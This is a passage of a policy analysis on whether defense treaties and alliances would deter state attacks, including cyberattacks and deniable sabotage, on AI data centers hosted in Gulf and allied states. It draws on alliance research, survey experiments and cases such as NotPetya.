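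Others doubt that the new allies would fight. Hamish Kinnear, an analyst at the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, told the Associated Press that Turkey and Pakistan were unlikely to send many troops and that Pakistan had done little under its earlier pact. Abdolreza Davari, an Iranian analyst and former politician, asked what difference the agreement could make to a country that had already withstood the United States and Israel.

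For an attacker already at war with the United States, the added damage it risks by striking a data center depends on who else might join the war. Turkey and Pakistan both border Iran. Suppose Iran saw a 10 percent chance that each would enter the war over a strike on a Saudi data center, and thought each could do 40 units of damage. Together they would add 8 units to the damage Iran expected from the strike. Davari is right that the United States can do more damage than Turkey and Pakistan, but it could perhaps add less than 8 units to the attacks it was already making. If Kinnear is right, though, the true chances of Turkey and Pakistan joining may be well below 10 percent.

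Qatar has also turned to Turkey. In October, Qatar's defense minister said the country was preparing a regional partnership to strengthen its air defenses, cybersecurity and ability to stop drones, Xinhua reported. Euronews' *Qatar plans new defence partnership and warns of energy crisis 'peak'* (2026) reports that Qatar was also keeping channels open with Iran. On November 13, Qatar and Turkey signed a mutual defense agreement that promises a "unified stance" against any external armed attack on either country, according to Reuters' *Turkey, Qatar sign mutual defence agreement, pledge unified stance against attack* (2026). They also agreed to consult on threats and hold more joint exercises.

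A "unified stance" could mean anything from issuing a joint press release to going to war together. Turkey already has troops at a base in Qatar, which makes its involvement more believable. It also has commercial reasons to sign. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is driving Turkey’s defense deals with Qatar, Gulf states* (2026) describes the war as a chance for Turkey to attract Gulf investment and sell more weapons. Turkey may want that business without wanting to fight for the Gulf states.

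NATO's promise doesn't cover the Gulf, but the alliance could still become involved if Iran bombed Turkish territory after Turkey fought for Qatar. Turkey could ask its allies for help under Article 5, though some would surely argue that it had chosen to enter the war.

The UAE has looked to France, which has had a military base in Abu Dhabi since 2009. The two countries' presidents oversaw the announcement of a new strategic defense partnership in October, according to Global Arab Network's *UAE and France Formalize Strategic Defense Partnership Framework* (2026), though such a partnership need not include a promise to fight. The UAE is also keeping its partnership with the United States, which Yousef Al Otaiba, its ambassador in Washington, called "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*, 2026). An ambassador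 would be expected to say this, but the UAE still depends on American companies and chips for its AI plans.

The Gulf states are also working more with one another. The National's *Qatar and Saudi Arabia sign defence co-operation agreement* (2026) reported a deal between the two countries on December 2. Their relations had improved since 2017, when Saudi Arabia led an embargo of Qatar that lasted more than three years. Neighbors can share radar data and warn each other of incoming drones, which would help protect a data center even if none of them retaliated against the attacker.

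By early December 2026, no Gulf state appeared to have moved closer to a ratified treaty with the United States. Euronews' *Qatar and Turkey announce a landmark defence alliance* (2026) reported that the United States was signaling that it would change its long-standing military presence in the region. Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security*, expects the United States to remain central to the region's defense but wants Gulf states to add other partners and rely more on diplomacy. None of the new partners can yet match American air power or interceptor supplies, so a Gulf host that wanted to deter a strike on its data centers would still need the United States most.

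## Do written defense commitments deter attacks, and are they kept?

A Gulf government that wants an American treaty assumes that signing one would change what an attacker expects. Political scientists have tested that assumption against two centuries of alliances and still disagree about whether it is true. They also disagree about how often allies fight when war breaks out, with estimates ranging from about a quarter of cases to three-quarters.

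### Why a promise on paper could matter

A promise is easy to make, so an adversary has reason to discount it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make one more believable. A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty for failing to follow through, mainly *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money up front that is gone whatever happens next, for example on mobilizing troops. Signing a treaty mostly ties hands, while building a new base mostly sinks costs.

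The difference is easier to see in a simple inequality. A patron responds to an attack on its ally when

S + A > F

where S is what the patron gains from responding even if it had promised nothing, A is the audience cost of staying out, and F is the cost of responding. Suppose S is 10 and F is 30. Without a promise, the patron stays out. A treaty that adds an audience cost of 25 brings the left side to 35, and the patron responds. Money already spent on a base is missing from the inequality because the patron has lost it either way. It can still influence an adversary, who may reason that only a patron with a high S would have spent so much.

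A treaty changes the outcome only for responses of moderate cost. This patron would respond with or without a treaty if F were 5, as it might be for a few sanctions, and would stay out either way if F were 60. S is probably small for a data center compared with the loss of an ally's territory, so a treaty would matter most for a response such as a limited round of air strikes.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the model can't easily explain. Slantchev (2005) offers one reason in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilizing troops costs money and also improves the odds of winning, so it works as both kinds of signal, and in a model that includes both effects, leaders can benefit from bluffing. American interceptor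 crews in a host state would also work as both kinds of signal.

The political scientist James Morrow asked in 2000 why states write alliances down when those with the same interests might fight together anyway. He argued that a formal alliance can reveal an existing intention to help, or create one by changing what a state gains or loses by helping. An alliance can reveal that intention only if it places some burden on the state, because a state with no intention of fighting would readily sign one that didn't. Written terms also let an adversary see who has promised what, and when. Poast and Dancy (2026), in *Alliance treaties*, distinguish formal alliances from mere friendship by their written form, but they add that treaties specify these terms while keeping a good deal of flexibility.

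Reiter (2025) challenges the idea that alliances tie leaders' hands. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, he argues that leaders dislike giving up the freedom to stay out of a war they don't want, so they prefer to sink costs and they write treaties with loopholes. He finds flexible language in every alliance since 1945. In the inequality, loopholes lower A, because a patron that sends only a protest note can deny having broken its word. Democracies seem particularly careful about what they promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined alliance treaties signed from 1815 to 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely to promise only consultation, and that their defense pacts were more likely to limit when the promise applies.

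### Why a patron might stay vague on purpose

A patron may not want its ally to feel completely safe, because an ally with a guarantee could take risks it would otherwise avoid, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Benson (2013) argues that *revisionist* states, those that want to change existing borders or arrangements, are more likely to start conflicts when their allies have promised support unconditionally. His 2012 book, *Constructing International Security*, explains why a patron might deliberately leave open whether it would intervene. The ally then has to be cautious, and the attacker can't rule out a response. American policy toward Taiwan is the usual example.

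Under the kind of ambiguity Benson describes, an adversary may know that its attack qualifies and still not know whether the patron will help. NATO's vagueness about cyberattacks is different because the allies have promised to help after an armed attack but won't say which cyberattacks count as one.

For data centers, the more likely moral hazard is complacency. A host with a firm guarantee might buy fewer interceptors or leave its cooling units exposed. A vaguer promise might encourage the host to build better defenses, but an attacker would also expect a weaker response.

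A new defense commitment can raise the risk of attack before it takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021) point out that few shifts in power are as large as the formation or expansion of an alliance, and that the states an alliance targets often see it coming. Such a state may prefer to fight early, while its opponent is still alone. A host could therefore be at greater risk while its treaty awaits a vote, although an adversary is unlikely to start a war merely to strike a data center before the treaty comes into force.

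### What two centuries of disputes show

Most statistical studies count *militarized interstate disputes*, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Each observation pairs a possible attacker with a possible target in a given year, so China and Japan appear twice for 1975, once with each as the possible attacker. Researchers then test whether states with defense pacts were less likely to become targets, after adjusting for factors such as distance and relative power.

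Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that earlier results were muddled because researchers had treated all alliances alike. A possible attacker can use a target's alliances and its own to judge how likely other states are to intervene, but this depends on what each agreement promises. In data from 1816 to 1944, she found that states were less likely to start disputes with a target that had a defense pact. They were more likely to start disputes when another state had promised to help them attack or to stay neutral.

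Johnson and Leeds extended the work to 2000 in a 2011 article and found that states with defense pacts suffered fewer attacks and weren't more likely to attack others. Williams explains in *Alliances and War* that they counted only pacts that could have influenced the particular attacker, excluding, for example, secret pacts and pacts whose terms didn't apply to that attacker. It is also right to count only the pacts that apply when assessing a data center, since NATO's promise, for example, doesn't extend to the Gulf.

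Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Do Alliances Really Deter*. They compared earlier and later conflict within ten-year windows, some of which had an alliance formed in the fifth year. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* reports that new alliances preceded more disputes and more wars before 1945, and that from 1945 to 2000 disputes became less likely after an alliance formed, but wars did not. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers interpret the overall pattern as support for the *steps-to-war* theory, in which alliances make rivals feel threatened and push them toward conflict.

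Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their finding held under many of the changes in method. They argued that the change that altered the result might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but was wrong for a test of deterrence.

The reply is partly fair, since the two designs answer somewhat different questions. A window around the signing includes the crisis that led to the alliance and the rival's first reaction to it. Norway signed its treaty in 1949, so a comparison of protected and unprotected states is more informative about its data centers. Qatar received its order only in September 2025, so the windows may be a better guide to the risk for its data centers.

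For a strike on a data center, the results for disputes also matter more than those for wars, because an attacker that destroys one building and stops has started a dispute but perhaps not a war. Both sides' data are consistent with defense pacts reducing disputes since 1945, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

Morrow's later reanalysis of both datasets, *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, suggests that a defense pact deters when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provokes conflict only when they don't. If so, an American treaty with Saudi Arabia would be more likely to deter Iran than to provoke it, because the two have been rivals for decades. A first American treaty with a host that has no serious quarrel with its neighbors would be riskier.

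Newer work has not settled whether defense commitments deter attacks. Williams ran a simple test on data from 1816 to 2014 and found no significant relationship in either direction. He attributes this to his crude measure, which counted a state as protected if it had any defensive ally, relevant or not. He also mentions a 2025 article by Seung-Whan Choi that tried to settle the question, and he expects more to follow. He recommends studying when alliances deter instead of whether they do. The answer probably depends in part on a treaty's wording. Some evidence links pacts that allow members to strike first with more violent conflict. The treaties with Japan and NATO do not raise this concern because they apply only after an armed attack.

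### Why a simple comparison misleads

States seek defense pacts when they feel threatened, so the states that have them may be the ones most likely to be attacked anyway.

Suppose 10 of 100 states have a dangerous neighbor and face a 20 percent chance of attack each year, while the other 90 face a 1 percent chance. The ten all sign defense pacts, which cut their risk to 10 percent. Anyone comparing the two groups would find that states with pacts suffered attacks ten times as often, even though the pacts had halved their risk.

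The bias can also make pacts look more effective than they are. A patron may prefer to sign with states it would have defended without a treaty, or with states that nobody wanted to attack. Researchers can adjust for distance and military strength, but a rival's intentions are very hard to measure.

*Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019) addresses this by jointly modeling whether a state has a relevant defense pact and whether a rival starts a dispute with that state. The method needs a variable that affects alliances without directly affecting attacks. The paper uses infant mortality, on the theory that a government under pressure to spend on its people will look to allies for defense and save on its own army. With Johnson and Leeds's data for 1816 to 2000, the deterrent effect disappears once the model accounts for how alliances form, and the pacts don't appear to provoke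 rivals either.

This result deserves some weight, but not enough to discard the earlier findings. Countries with high infant mortality may also be poor and badly governed, which could invite attack in ways that the paper's controls for income and civil war don't fully capture. An average effect of zero could also hide large effects in both directions. According to the paper, a rival won't be deterred by an ally it considers unreliable, so a dataset that mixes reliable and unreliable allies might show no effect on average. That average may not apply to Japan, whose ally is not typical.

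### How often allies fight when called on

In 1980, Alan Sabrosky found that allies rarely fought together. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell published a study in 2000 that found allies kept their commitments at a much higher rate. In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the data into the twenty-first century and found a lower rate than the 2000 study had.

| Count | Wars from | How the researchers scored a case | Promises kept |
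|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Did the allies fight on the same side once war came? | About 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | Did the war trigger the treaty's actual terms, and did the ally do what they required? | About 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Much the same, over a longer period | About 50%: 66% before 1945, 22% after |

The first two figures differ mainly because the studies defined a promise differently. Sabrosky counted an ally that stayed out of a war as unreliable even if its treaty didn't oblige it to fight. A treaty against Russia, for example, doesn't oblige an ally to join a war with France. Leeds and her colleagues read the treaties and excluded such cases. *Previous commitments & future promises* reflects the optimism that followed, reporting that most states honor their commitments when called upon.

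The drop to 22 percent since 1945 is harder to explain away because it was measured with the stricter approach. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also found that states kept defense pacts only 41 percent of the time over the whole period, well below the rate for promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep because staying out of a war is easier than joining one. The mix of treaties probably also changed after 1945, when large regional pacts became common. When a war triggers one of these pacts, every member that stays out can count as a separate failure.

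The United States' record of keeping its commitments looks especially bad. Under one way of scoring the wars since 1945, it has fulfilled no defense commitments. Yet most of its alliances have lasted, and many governments still rely on them for security.

Reiter finds no clear violation of any alliance treaty since 1945, once he allows for the treaties' flexible wording. *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances* (Reiter, 2025) covers NATO, the alliance with Taiwan, and the Manila Pact, a 1954 treaty for Southeast Asia. In all three, the United States and others used the wording to justify staying out of conflicts they wanted to avoid. He treats President Johnson's 1964 decision to fight in Vietnam as the one exception. An ally that stays out of a war can therefore be recorded as failing its commitment in one dataset and as complying with the treaty in Reiter's. The first measure is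 more useful to an attacker, because an ally that stays out does the attacker no damage, even if the treaty allowed it to stay out.

#### Tested alliances are not typical ones

None of these percentages estimates r_p, the chance that the patron retaliates, because they cover only alliances that were challenged. Attackers also tend to strike when they expect the victim's allies to stay out.

In a hypothetical set of 100 alliances, 80 allies would fight if their partner were attacked and 20 would not. Attackers can usually tell which is which, so they challenge 10 of the unreliable alliances and, by mistake, 2 of the reliable ones. Researchers would record that allies kept 2 promises out of 12, or 17 percent, even though 80 percent of all the allies would have fought if called on.

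The same reasoning complicates the case for deterrence. If attackers avoid firm alliances, a low rate of kept promises is partly a sign that firm alliances deterred attacks, but it doesn't show how many of today's alliances are firm. Nuclear weapons may have strengthened this effect by scaring attackers away from the strongest alliances, so that mostly weak ones were tested.

Nieman and Gibler find that an ally's reliability depends more on the strategic setting than on democracy or shared values. They also ask why the NATO members most exposed to Russia are the most skeptical that NATO would defend them. Their finding suggests that an adversary should look at what the patron stands to lose in a region. Bahrain is a monarchy with only a promise of talks, but it hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, which gives the United States a reason to respond regardless of that promise.

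### Does a treaty make the public want to fight?

Audience costs depend on whether the public cares about broken promises. In a 2021 article, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested this with survey experiments on Americans. People read about a country under attack and said whether the United States should send its military to help. The researchers told some people that the country had an alliance treaty with the United States and others that it didn't. They also varied other details, such as American stakes and the likely cost.

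Reading about a treaty greatly increased people's support for intervening. Those who read about one worried more about America's reputation if the country stayed out, and felt a stronger moral duty to help. The effect was greatest when the stakes were low, the costs were high and the victim was not a democracy.

That last combination fits the UAE and Qatar rather well. Both are monarchies, and many Americans would see little at stake in a burned server hall there. If the experiments are a good guide, a treaty would add most to public support for a response in hosts like these, which now lack one. If Japan were attacked, the public would probably favor a response even if the 1960 treaty added little support.

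Tomz and Weeks compared a treaty with no treaty. Qatar's executive order falls between the two, so their results can't show how much of a treaty's effect it would produce. The part of that effect that comes from loyalty might carry over, since a president has given America's word. But opponents of a war could say that the country never agreed to the commitment, which would be much harder to argue after a Senate vote.

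Other research on treaties and executive agreements suggests that an adversary should expect less from Qatar's order than from a treaty with the same words, particularly after the president who signed it leaves office. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, explains that commitments and costly signals are different mechanisms that scholars had often confused. In earlier work on American agreements, she argued that a president who chooses a treaty sends a stronger signal, because winning over the Senate takes effort that an insincere president would avoid. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko later found that agreements the United States made as treaties lasted longer than those it made as executive agreements. However, most of the agreements he studied had nothing to do with defense, and Qatar's order isn't an agreement.

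Surveys are also a weak guide to the first response to an attack, because a president could order strikes within hours of losing an American-owned data center, before most voters had heard of the host state. Public opinion would matter more in a long campaign, or if the president wanted an excuse to stay out.

### Do small forces work as tripwires?

Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of modern deterrence theory, thought that a few thousand American troops in West Berlin helped deter the Soviet Union even though they couldn't have stopped an invasion. Their deaths would probably have drawn the United States into the war, which makes them the classic example of a tripwire force.

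In a 2021 article, *The Truth About Tripwires*, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disputed the idea that small forces deter attacks by acting as tripwires. They argued that a small force can't prevent an attacker from seizing its objective quickly, and that the attacker may doubt that a handful of deaths would lead to a major war. A patron might prefer to bring its dead home and negotiate. Reiter has since argued from archival research that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy didn't send small contingents to Europe in order to commit themselves to war in this way.

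Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire theory's claim about public opinion in 2023. In their survey experiments, American deaths in an attack on an ally increased support for war much less than the theory requires. By contrast, Tomz and Weeks found that respondents reacted strongly to a written promise. The American public may care more about having given its word than about the presence of troops, though the two teams used different scenarios, so their results are only loosely comparable.

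Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg concluded in 2022 that forces able to fight reassure allies better than token ones. A survey experiment published in June 2025 found that diplomatic statements of support reassured South Koreans, as did conventional and nuclear signals. But reassuring an ally is different from deterring an adversary, which has less reason to be swayed by a statement because it has no wish to believe it.

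Nuclear weapons stationed abroad provide a related test, because deploying them on an ally's territory costs the patron money up front but adds little to what it could do from home. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared these deployments with announced defense commitments, using data from 1950 to 2000. Formal alliances with nuclear states were associated with fewer attacks, and stationing the weapons on the ally's soil didn't strengthen the effect, which again suggests that the promise mattered more than the deployment.

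Large American bases still matter. *Being There* notes that troops already in place allow a faster and more decisive intervention, but it also warns that deployments can provoke a rival, and it says that theory and evidence on their effects were lacking. The American forces in Japan include aircraft and ships that could hit back the same day. Those forces would raise C_p, the damage the patron can do, even if the deaths of American troops changed nobody's mind in Washington.

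The tripwire effect is particularly weak for a data center. An invading army has to go through or around the troops in its way, but a drone can fly past a barracks and hit the server hall behind it. A strike that kills no troops doesn't set off the tripwire. The troops near Stargate UAE would therefore protect it mainly by making an attacker worry that a drone could miss and kill some of them.

### What carries over to a strike on one building

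The dispute data are the most relevant here because they would include a missile strike on another country as a use of force. But they also include threats, naval standoffs and seizures of fishing boats. A pact that discouraged many of these might do little to deter a planned strike on a valuable target, and the historical record contains very few precision attacks on a foreign company's commercial buildings.

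Counts of how often states keep their defense commitments apply less well to strikes on data centers, because they cover only wars. They would leave out a strike that killed nobody and led to no further fighting. Nobody seems to have counted how often patrons respond to small attacks on their allies, which is the figure an adversary would most want. Single cases, such as Iran's cyberattack on Albania, aren't enough to estimate it.

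In the war data, the patron usually has to decide whether to join a fight that could kill thousands of people. After a strike on a data center, it can instead freeze assets, sink a patrol boat or bomb the base that launched the drones. These responses are less risky for the patron, so it should be more willing to use one. But the attacker's expected loss may be no greater. With invented numbers, a 22 percent chance of a war that does 100 units of damage gives the attacker an expected loss of 22 units, while an 80 percent chance of a limited response that does 15 units gives an expected loss of only 12. Flexible treaty wording makes a limited response easier to choose, because the patron can claim to have kept its promise.

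A patron that defends an invaded ally can also hope to free territory. A strike on data centers takes no territory, so a response can only punish the attacker or destroy weapons it might use next. This lowers S in the inequality, and the patron's decision to respond then depends more on reputation. If the attacker threatens to strike again, S rises because a response might save the remaining data centers.

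American ownership of a data center could also make a US response more likely, regardless of the host state's treaty status. Voters might be angrier about the loss of an Amazon building than a Japanese or Emirati one, and Amazon would lobby for a response. The alliance studies can't test this because they record which states had defense commitments, not who owned the target.

The statistics are least informative about an attacker already at war with the patron, as Iran was in 2026, because most studies measure whether a state starts a new dispute, and a pact can hardly deter a fight that has begun. The data also omit attacks that are never attributed, such as a fire that investigators don't trace to a foreign government. Fewer recorded disputes since 1945 therefore can't show whether treaties discouraged sabotage or encouraged attackers to hide it.

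## Does a treaty still protect a data center against cyberattack or deniable sabotage?

A treaty protects a data center less well against an attack that its victims can't trace. Short of an open missile strike, an adversary has four broad ways to disable a site abroad:

- It can break into the site's networks to erase data, spoil a training run or damage equipment.
- It can sabotage the power or cooling supply, some of which may be outside the fence.
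- It can have someone set a fire.
- It can have a proxy, such as a militia it arms or criminals it pays, do any of these things or attack openly with drones.

Deniable attacks differ in what they conceal. After a careful cyber intrusion, the operator may not know that anyone attacked, because chips and pumps also fail for ordinary reasons. A fire is obvious, but investigators may need months to rule out an accident. When a militia attacks with drones, the attack is plain and the only doubt is who ordered it.

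Suppose two hosts differ only in their treaty status. The extra escalation cost that the treaty creates is then

treaty gap = a(m) × Δr_p × C_p

where a(m) is the chance of attribution, Δr_p is how much the treaty raises the chance that the patron retaliates, and C_p is the damage the patron would do. The host's own retaliation cancels out because it is the same in both cases.

In an example with invented numbers, a missile strike is certain to be attributed, the treaty raises the chance of American retaliation from 30 percent to 90, and the retaliation does 100 units of damage. The treaty then adds 60 units to the damage an attacker should expect. If the attacker uses sabotage that has only a 30 percent chance of being attributed, the treaty adds 18 units. If the treaty also raises the chance of a response to sabotage only from 20 percent to 40, it adds 6. If that response is sanctions worth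 20 units instead of air strikes, it adds 1.2. Experiments and past cases give some idea of how far each of these factors really falls.

### How the method of attack changes support for retaliation

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran the best-known experiment on this question and published it in full in 2019. A briefing from the research firm NSI (2018) describes its nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant, which varied the type of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and its effect (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

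Kreps and Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans online and summarized the results for the political science site Good Authority. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, 55 percent to a conventional attack and 62 percent to a nuclear one. Because the number of deaths was the same, the 13-percentage-point gap between the cyberattack and the conventional attack came from the method alone. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find malware less frightening than bombs, or may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker.

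Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that covertness matters most. Their survey varied the method of attack, the damage, how certain the government was about the attacker and how long it took to identify them. Slow or uncertain attribution lowered support for retaliation for both physical attacks and cyberattacks. If they are right, a fire of unknown cause could give an adversary much of the protection from retaliation that malware does. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a related survey of 2,025 people, who chose between pairs of scenarios. In one, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible; in the other, 40 percent certain that it was Britain. Support for retaliation depended on how certain the government was.

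Researchers disagree about how much public support for retaliation depends on the damage. Hedgecock and Sukin found high support whatever the scale of the attack. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people television reports of cyber and conventional terrorism. They found that cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Few people work in a server hall at night, so if the second study is right, an adversary could badly damage a data center without creating much public support for retaliation.

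An attacker can also lie about its involvement, which may reduce public support for retaliation. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) reports a survey in which 954 Americans read that someone had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them, and that independent observers said the attacking ships looked Iranian. Some then read that Iran claimed responsibility, and others that it denied any involvement. Compared with the claim, the denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale and support for air strikes by 22 percent. In a second survey of 477 people that named Qatar as the attacker, the effect was about 50 percent larger.

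A third survey, of 492 people, added evidence against Iran from satellite images, eyewitnesses and several governments' intelligence. With this evidence, the denial had less than a quarter of its original effect. A government that can publish good evidence can therefore remove most of the benefit an attacker gets from lying. Publishing evidence is harder after a network intrusion because it may reveal how the victim's intelligence agencies work.

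#### Military officers in training

Most of these surveys measure public opinion, but *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no known sponsor, and it used either a cyberattack or armed force.

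After a cyberattack, about 41 percent of the cadets chose a response that went a step beyond the original attack, such as answering malware with bombs. After an armed attack, only 5 percent did. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because a cyberattack leaves more room to escalate. But the pattern remained when Sukin and Hedgecock compared the answers with what random choice would produce. When an Iranian-sponsored group used a cyberattack, 54 percent of the cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance.

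But the responses to deniable attacks were milder. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent of the cadets wanted to strike Iran with physical force, compared with only 7 percent when the attacker was a group with known ties to Iran. Most cadets in the second condition wanted to hit the group instead, although 71 percent of them thought its ties to Iran were strong. In the formula, deniability seems to lower C_p, as the attacking state feels it, more than it lowers r_p.

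An adversary still couldn't count on a mild response. A third of the cadets chose physical force after a cyberattack, so the supposed barrier between cyberattacks and physical retaliation is not very firm. But the cadets were reacting to American casualties, and they may be more hawkish than the civilians who would make the decision.

Wargames suggest more restraint. Kreps and Schneider report that in crisis games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to answer it with military force. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of escalation. Shandler, in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, found that responding with even a minor cyberattack that has little practical effect can satisfy voters who expect a forceful response.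 A president could therefore appear to keep a promise to a host state while doing the attacker very little harm.

### When the victim is an ally

Those experiments mostly concern attacks on the respondents' own country. If a data center in Tokyo or Oslo were struck, Americans would have to decide whether to retaliate on behalf of an ally.

In December 2022, researchers asked 1,424 Americans about a hypothetical destructive cyberattack by Russia on Britain or by China on Japan. They reminded half of them that the United States and the victim had promised to defend each other. The reminder increased support for retaliating with a cyberattack but had no significant effect on support for conventional military force. People were also more willing to retaliate with a cyberattack when the victim was Britain rather than Japan. Telling people that the attack had killed more than a hundred of the ally's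 citizens made no clear difference.

On this evidence, a treaty raises r_p after a cyberattack, but mainly for a mild response. The experiment probably understates the effect, because Britain and Japan are well-known allies and participants who weren't reminded of the treaty may have had it in mind anyway. It also can't show how Americans would react to an attack on a host with no treaty. An earlier experiment by Lindsey Guenther and Paul Musgrave compared allies with other countries and found that a treaty increased support for helping the victim of a Russian cyberattack. That support was weaker when people feared further retaliation or when the target was civilian, as most data centers are.

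A patron may also be slower than the host to decide who was responsible. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, told some people that an unclaimed terrorist attack had hit their own country and others that it had hit a different one. Given the same evidence, the first group was more confident about who did it, partly because they were angrier. Governments showed the same difference after the 2019 attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman, when the United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany said the evidence was too thin.

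The formula could therefore use a separate chance of attribution for each government. If a host is 80 percent likely to reach a firm conclusion and its patron only 50 percent, the treaty gap depends on the lower figure. Bloch and McManus expect doubt to affect third countries at least as much as victims, since a government that would rather stay out can use it as an excuse.

### What governments did after real attacks

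On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. It spread around the world and wiped computers at companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a European satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, which cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

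Since 2024, European governments have also blamed Russia for a series of fires and explosions, often the work of local people whom Russian agents recruited online.

| Attack | Time until a government publicly blamed Russia | Main public response |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Four days for Ukraine; about seven and a half months for the United States and Britain | American sanctions in March 2018; EU sanctions and American criminal charges in 2020 |
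| Viasat network, February 2022 | About 11 weeks for the United States, Britain and the EU | Joint condemnation |
| Warehouse fire in London, March 2024 | About five weeks | Britain expelled Russia's defense attaché and later jailed the arsonists |
| Shopping center fire in Warsaw, May 2024 | One year | Poland closed a Russian consulate |
| Railway explosion in Poland, November 2025 | About three days | Poland closed the last Russian consulate and sent soldiers to guard infrastructure |
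| Poland's power grid, winter of 2025–26 | About half a year for Britain | EU sanctions in July 2026 |

Every attack in the table damaged property or services in at least one NATO country, but no member invoked Article 5 and no government publicly responded with military force. As in Albania, the difficulty of identifying the attacker only partly explains this restraint. Governments eventually named Russia in each case, and then chose responses that did Russia little harm.

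NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, some of it to companies inside the United States, and the United States responded with sanctions nine months later. An adversary therefore has little reason to expect a stronger response on behalf of a host. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia was aiming at Ukraine and may not have meant the malware to spread so far. The Viasat attack is closer to a strike on a data center abroad, since an American company owned the network and lost equipment across Europe. The United States condemned Russia and helped Ukraine, but announced no separate punishment for the damage to Viasat.

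One case suggests that governments respond differently to sabotage when it could kill people. In July 2024, parcels caught fire at shipping hubs in Germany and Britain, and investigators suspected a rehearsal for attacks on flights to North America. The New York Times later reported that senior American officials had privately warned Moscow to stop.

These cases can't show how much the treaty helped, because nearly all the hosts had the same one. Governments may also have retaliated in ways known to Russia but not to outsiders.

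### The ladder of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, arranges attacks on AI projects into an escalation ladder. From the mildest to the most severe, its steps are:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or quietly making a training run go worse.
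3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacking many data centers at once or threatening things unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing toward overwhelming AI power. It calls the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper notes that covert sabotage is easier to hide because training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes. It considers physical attacks probably unnecessary.

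A deniable fire or a proxy's drone attack has no clear place on the ladder. Both are physical attacks, which would put them above any cyberattack. But if Hedgecock and Sukin are right that covertness matters more than method, an unexplained fire might provoke less retaliation than a cyberattack that the attacker admits.

The paper also has two conflicting aims. It calls for each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but it also favors attacks that leave few signs. Pischedda and colleagues explain that a threat works only if the target can tell who is making it. A state can stay hidden if it only wants to stop one training run, but to discourage the next one it has to let its rival know it was responsible, which raises a(m).

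*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly assumes that a rival's project is on the rival's own soil. Its example is a government compound in the American desert, and it advises building data centers far from cities so that an attack would spare the cities. It doesn't examine what happens when an American project is in Abu Dhabi or Johor, where China could sabotage it without touching American territory. To respond in kind, the United States would probably have to attack a data center inside China, which would be a bigger escalation than the original sabotage. The host's treaty status would matter most at the fourth step, where an open physical attack could trigger a defense treaty, and much less at the second, covert sabotage.

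In separate replies in 2025, analysts at RAND and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold questioned whether such threats would work at all. The RAND analysts doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence, and Arnold argued that states can't observe a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. A host government could help make that progress visible by allowing inspections, though its American tenants might object. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats much of the ladder as unfinished, including how countries could communicate their ladders to each other, keep retaliation narrow and de-escalate afterward.

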